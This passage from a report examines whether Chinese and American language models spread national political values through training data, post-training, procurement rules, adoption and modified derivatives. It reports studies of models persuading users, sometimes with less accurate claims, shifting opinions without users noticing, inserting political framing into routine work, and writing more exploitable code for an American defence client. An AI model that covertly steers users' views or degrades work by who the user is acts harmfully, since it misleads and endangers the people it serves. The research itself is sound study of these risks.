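The researchers first checked whether training data contains state-coordinated media, meaning news text scripted or curated by a government. They compared about 730,000 such Chinese articles with CulturaX, a public dataset of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language part, shared long passages with those articles, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.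 Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of this material by blocking those sites.

Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so in the second study Waight and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation. They gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3 and 10 percent of the phrases, which suggests that their training data included the text.

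The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2, a small open-weight model with little Chinese in its training data, on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons. Other articles from state-controlled newspapers had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

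The researchers could not retrain commercial models in this way, so they compared the models' answers in different languages. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, with both answers translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to Beijing 75.3 percent of the time. On subjects other than China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by chance. The fifth study found the same tendency in several commercial models, using questions people had asked online.

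The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models were more likely to portray the government favourably in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones, or slightly less so.

Only the Llama study directly tests whether state media changes a model's answers, and it trained a small, old model on a high concentration of state media. The language comparisons have another possible explanation: people writing in Chinese may view China more favourably than people writing in English, even when officials haven't scripted their words. Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive, but argue that state media best explains all six. They also repeated the memorisation, language and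 cross-country studies on the newest models available at publication, so the pattern is not confined to GPT-3.5.

If they are right, Beijing has influenced American models it neither built nor regulates, probably without trying to. But this influence has limited reach as soft power, because it is strongest in Chinese, and most people who read Chinese already live under the Chinese government and its media. The most likely foreign audience is in Taiwan. When Waight and colleagues tested the retrained Llama in other languages and scripts, the effect was largest in Traditional Chinese, which people in Taiwan use, followed by Japanese.

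### Pretraining or post-training?

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) trace national bias to a different stage of training. They compared the base versions of seven small open-weight models, which had only been through pretraining, with the chat versions that their developers produced by post-training. The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent varied which country was the aggressor and also asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of picking the first answer would not look like a political preference.

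Six of the seven base models were close to neutral towards China. Post-training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Its base version was almost balanced, at −0.15 on a logarithmic scale where 0 is neutral, but its chat version scored +2.91, which means it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

Qwen was also the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China, and its preference was much weaker when Bladon and Bent let it explain its reasoning before choosing. With only seven models, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur by chance one time in eight. Base models are also hard to question because their developers have not yet trained them to answer. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have a leaning their test does not reveal.

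Research on translation points towards pretraining instead. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that the less probable a political party's texts were under the base model, the worse models tended to translate them, even after post-training.

Waight and Bladon disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Waight and colleagues compared languages and asked about China's leaders and institutions, while Bladon and Bent compared stages of training and used hypothetical disputes, leaving out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang. Each study also contains some evidence for the other's explanation. Waight and colleagues gave their retrained Llama standard post-training in English before testing it, and it still leaned towards Beijing. All seven of Bladon and Bent's base models were at least slightly more favourable to China in Chinese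 than in English, as Waight's account would predict. Pretraining may give a model different associations in each language, and post-training may then determine how strongly they appear in its answers.

To test this, researchers would need to follow a single model through training. Bladon and Bent suggest using a project like OLMo, which releases versions of its models from different stages. Researchers could ask each version the same questions in Chinese and English, using a measure that works equally well before and after post-training. A stronger experiment would pretrain two copies of a model, one with state-coordinated media in its training data and one without, and then put both through several kinds of post-training. If the copies still differed after every kind of post-training, the bias would come at least partly from pretraining. If some kinds removed the difference, developers would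 have a practical way to correct it.

### American rules on model ideology

The US government also sets ideological conditions for language models, but only for those it buys. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. "Woke" is a mostly disparaging term for progressive views on subjects such as race and gender. The order tells federal agencies to buy only models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to the summary in ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

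In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, turned these principles into contract terms. OMB's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to include the terms whenever they seek to buy a language model. Agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, before using any option to extend them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on 8 May to put the memo into practice.

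The American rules are much narrower than China's, which apply to every generative AI service open to the mainland public and can be enforced with fines or closure. An American company that rejects the federal terms loses government business but can still sell the same model to everyone else. Unlike China's testing standard, the two American principles don't list forbidden political content, and a model can criticise the president while following both.

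But both governments rely on broad terms that officials have to interpret. Buyl and colleagues argue that neutrality has no agreed definition, so rules that enforce it are open to political abuse. The title of the executive order gives this concern some support, since it singles out the ideology of one side in American politics. Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's coauthors, says in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) that he would rather regulation protected a variety of models by preventing monopolies, much as democracies protect a free press.

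The order could also affect people outside the government. If a company finds it cheaper to train one model for all its customers, as Chinese developers do, the version it sells abroad may also reflect the federal terms. Finding out whether this has happened would require comparing models from before and after the order. The order's demand for neutrality is also in tension with the AI Action Plan's call for open models founded on American values. A model can meet both demands only if American values count as neutral, and many people in other countries would say they don't.

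## Do these values survive adoption abroad, and do they change what people think?

A model's defaults can influence people abroad only if they use it. American companies lead in chatbots, where people are most likely to ask about politics, while Chinese companies lead in the downloadable models that programmers build into their own software.

### How far the models have spread

The broadest estimate of chatbot use comes from Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a RAND Corporation study of web traffic in 135 countries. Visits to Chinese sites rose by 460 percent in two months around the launch of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, but American models still received about 93 percent of all visits that August. Web traffic data exclude anyone who runs a downloaded model (Conversable Economist, *US China competition for AI markets*, 2026).

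Chinese companies do better in phone apps. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *China Expands Its Global AI Power*, Android users had downloaded American chatbots 1.35 billion times from Google's app store and Chinese ones 205 million times. The Chinese share was 47 percent in the Philippines, 38 percent in Indonesia and Peru, and 30 percent in Mexico. Dola, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, was the leading Chinese app with 144 million downloads, compared with 58 million for DeepSeek. The foundation credits heavy social media advertising for much of this growth. The studies described earlier mostly tested DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, so they reveal little about Dola's political defaults.

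DeepSeek is strongest where American services face restrictions. Its estimated market share is 56 percent in Belarus and 49 percent in Cuba, according to AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*. Both governments are already friendly to Beijing, so China has less to gain there from changing people's minds. DeepSeek's growth in Africa may matter more. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* attributes this growth partly to promotion and partnerships with firms such as the Chinese phone maker Huawei.

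Chinese models have a large lead among programmers on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that in the week to 22 November, six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The three American models in the top nine processed 19 trillion. But 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, an article on a Chinese state news site, notes that American models remain strong in writing software, the largest category of spending. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of that category and the leading Chinese model 10 percent. OpenRouter's totals are worldwide and leave out customers who buy directly from a developer.

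Downloads favour China too. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million by March 2026. In August, Alibaba announced that developers had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026, but Alibaba and Hugging Face may not count downloads in the same way.

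Download counts are poor evidence that anyone has read a model's political opinions. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with under 1 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the main chatbots, account for 83 percent of all downloads. One of them, which developers downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, only converts text into numbers for uses such as search.

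ChinaFile reports that censorship has not held back Chinese models in general, although observers expected it to when Baidu launched Ernie Bot in 2023. In a 2025 survey of 292 European AI users, cited by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), 87 percent were willing to use Chinese models. Users are more likely to choose these models for their price than for their politics. A programmer who picks Qwen because it is cheap may never see its answers about Taiwan, or may see them and not care.

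### Possible limits on open models

Beijing may restrict this spread. In July 2026, while Xi Jinping was promoting open source in Shanghai, regulators were reportedly discussing limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, including open-weight ones. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) describes the dilemma for China, which wants to control its most valuable technology while making the rest of the world depend on it.

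On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas, but not when foreigners use a model through a website or app. Technology already released as open source would be exempt, as Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) confirms. Future open releases would get simplified licensing. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

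Companies are still releasing weights so far. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. On 3 December, DeepSeek recommitted to open weights but added a separate approval for them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so a model it approves for its own app may never be available to download. A column in Singapore's Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can.

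Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, doubts that fear of dissent would prompt a crackdown, because the authorities already monitor the Chinese internet closely and the models have some political limits trained into them. He thinks cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger.

Restrictions would strengthen China's influence in some ways and weaken it in others. If foreigners could use Chinese models only through Chinese services, developers could filter every answer and nobody abroad could retrain the models. But China would lose some of the goodwill it has earned by giving models away, and foreign companies would have reason to distrust their supplier, as they did when Washington cut off Fable 5.

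### What remains after others modify a model

Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, tested whether Chinese political positions survive when others train a Chinese model further. They put 300 questions in Chinese to 25 open models: 17 Chinese models, four versions of Qwen that Japanese companies trained further for their own market, and four of Meta's Llama models. The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published to help developers meet the government's safety requirements.

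Ito and Takaguchi searched the answers for stock phrases, as Pan and Xu had, but counted hedges such as "As an AI language model" as well as refusals. These phrases appeared in 40.7 percent of answers from the Chinese models, 11.7 percent from the Japanese derivatives and 5.8 percent from Llama. The derivatives varied widely. Two never refused or hedged, one did so in 11 percent of its answers, and one did so in 36 percent, close to the Chinese average.

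The wording of some answers is better evidence of Chinese influence than the refusal rates. One derivative called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China", and another called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Refusals are harder to interpret because many developers would block some of the questions, such as one about how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence. Llama 2 13B, an American model, refused 21 percent of the questions, about twice as many as one of the two derivatives that kept Chinese positions.

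Ito and Takaguchi also asked their questions in Chinese, although the derivatives were meant for Japanese users. Chinese models often lean less towards Beijing in other languages, so a customer asking in Japanese might see less of this. The study shows that further training can remove much of a model's politics but does not always do so. All four derivatives had received extra training on Japanese text, so this training alone cannot explain why only two kept the official positions.

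Companies that set out to change a model's politics report much larger effects. In October 2026, Interpretic AI published a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), Interpretic tested both versions on 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's set. Another language model judged 98 of the original's answers to be censored, compared with 4 of the modified version's. A second company, Hirundo, reported that the share of answers showing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6 to 4 percent in its own modified Qwen model.

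Both companies have an interest in these results. Each publishes the model it tested, and Hirundo also sells services for evaluating and fixing models. Interpretic did not name the model that graded the answers or say whether people had checked the grades. Interpretic also warns that a substantive answer may not be correct.

Independent tests suggest that removing refusals may leave softer forms of censorship in place. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards China, but that the original lean could still reappear. Researchers at the China Media Project, in a study funded by MPF, tested models from ten companies, including derivatives, and found none completely free of official Chinese guidance. They had earlier found that versions of DeepSeek that others had "uncensored" still gave the official framing. The ten-company study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure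 how often users would encounter this guidance.

Most adopters may never try to remove a model's political values. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models, according to Constellation Research. But The AI Wire lists 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into a file format for running them on ordinary computers, and these conversions are not attempts to change the models' political values.

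The AI Wire reports that most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters are built on Chinese models. The political defaults of Chinese models could therefore reach people through products with American names. The licences often do not require a company to reveal which model it started from.

Adopters can also add their own restrictions. MPF points to cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates where local developers adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or promote narrower definitions of rights. The adapted models reflect a local agenda as well as a Chinese one.

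### Experiments on readers and writers

Several large experiments show that a chatbot can change political opinions when someone instructs it to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. The most persuasive combination of model and instructions moved opinions by about 16 percentage points compared with a control group. Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

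In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that argued for one of the leading candidates. In the United States, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effect on voters who opposed the model's candidate was about 10 points.

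A model probably has less effect on people's views when it answers an ordinary question than when it is used to campaign. The role of factual claims in persuasion also suggests that different kinds of censorship have different effects. A refusal to discuss Tiananmen gives the user no claims to be persuaded by, while a long and confident account of Xinjiang's economic growth might change some minds.

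*Hidden Persuaders*, by Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), comes closer to testing the effect of a model's default leaning. 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with one of three American models, none of which was instructed to persuade them. Afterwards, the Democratic candidate's lead among these voters had grown from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This suggests that a model's default leaning can influence voters, but the experiment compared the same voters before and after the conversation, so some of the change could have come from thinking about the election.

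For *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 Americans a liberal model, a conservative model or, for comparison, a neutral one to consult about political questions, some on obscure subjects. Both Democrats and Republicans who used a biased model moved towards its bias, even when it went against their own party. People abroad who know little about Tibet or Taiwan might be similarly easy to influence, though they might also have little reason to ask about them.

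A model can also influence people who are not asking it for information. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their writing and their answers to a later survey both moved towards that side. Many did not notice that the assistant was biased.

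*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) is the most relevant experiment on culture. In it, 118 people in India and the United States wrote about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without suggestions from an American model. When Indians began to write about a favourite food or holiday, the model might suggest pizza or Christmas. The suggestions made Indian participants' writing more like the Americans', both in what they described and how they described it. This is direct evidence that an American model's defaults affect what foreigners write, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone's opinion of the United States changed.

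None of these experiments tested whether the default values of a model built in one country change the political views of users in another. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people in Kenya or Indonesia to get a Chinese model, an American model or neither for several months, letting those with a model use it as they liked, and then comparing the groups' opinions of China and the United States. The study would also show how often users ask about politics.

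### From changed minds to benefits for a state

Even a lasting change of opinion may not benefit the country that built the model. An Indian who writes in a more American style has not become more likely to support American trade policy. An American model that made people abroad more liberal could even make them less friendly to the American government while conservatives were in power. A Chinese model that persuaded Kenyans that Taiwan belongs to China would serve a known Chinese aim more directly, provided Kenya's government heeded public opinion on Taiwan.

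The evidence of benefits to China mostly concerns goodwill and trade. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese technology "might look more kindly on China in general" and that Qwen users might buy more Chinese cloud services. Both are possibilities rather than findings. MPF describes a more concrete gain from 2024, when China and African Union leaders agreed on a plan that included help with AI in exchange for the Union's adherence to China's vision of AI security. In Nye's terms, however, a government that changes its position in return for aid is being paid, and the agreement did not depend on what any chatbot had told African users.

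The strongest reason to doubt that these models have political influence is that much of their use is not political. Writing software, for example, is the largest category of spending on OpenRouter. Those who worry about Chinese models reply that political content can appear in routine work even when nobody asks for it. In Ozerov's tests, models inserted terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. A translator or civil servant who missed such a term could pass it on to many readers.

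When Hirundo told Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder that it was writing a web service for an American defence contractor, attackers could exploit 70 percent of the resulting programs, compared with 59 percent for a Chinese contractor. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* also describes this result. The test covered one model and one task, which was chosen because it showed the clearest gap, and could not show whether anyone intended the difference. If the effect is real, it is a security problem and would damage China's reputation rather than improve it.

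Visible censorship should also reduce a model's credibility, which Nye considered essential to soft power. The adoption figures are consistent with this, because a company can use a model for code without trusting it on history. A stronger objection is that users cannot distrust an omission they never notice, and the writing experiments show that people often miss bias even when it is in front of them. But this describes hidden influence more than attraction. If someone adopts Beijing's account of Xinjiang from a product with a Japanese or American name, China may gain a sympathetic opinion, but it gets no credit for the product.

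Users who dislike a model's answers can, in principle, switch to another. Programmers seem to switch readily. According to The AI Wire, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 68 percent of agent traffic to Hugging Face in April 2026, 6 percent in May and 44 percent in July. Switching is harder for someone in Cuba who cannot easily reach American services, or for someone whose phone came with DeepSeek as its default chatbot. Most people also have little reason to look for another model if theirs answers their everyday questions well.

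Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that scale makes these defaults dangerous, because every new use of a Chinese model can reproduce the same controls and narratives. A shift in opinion too small to notice in one conversation could matter across hundreds of millions of them. But this argument applies more strongly to American models, which received most of the world's chatbot visits. It also depends on how much each conversation shifts opinion, which researchers have not yet measured for ordinary use abroad.
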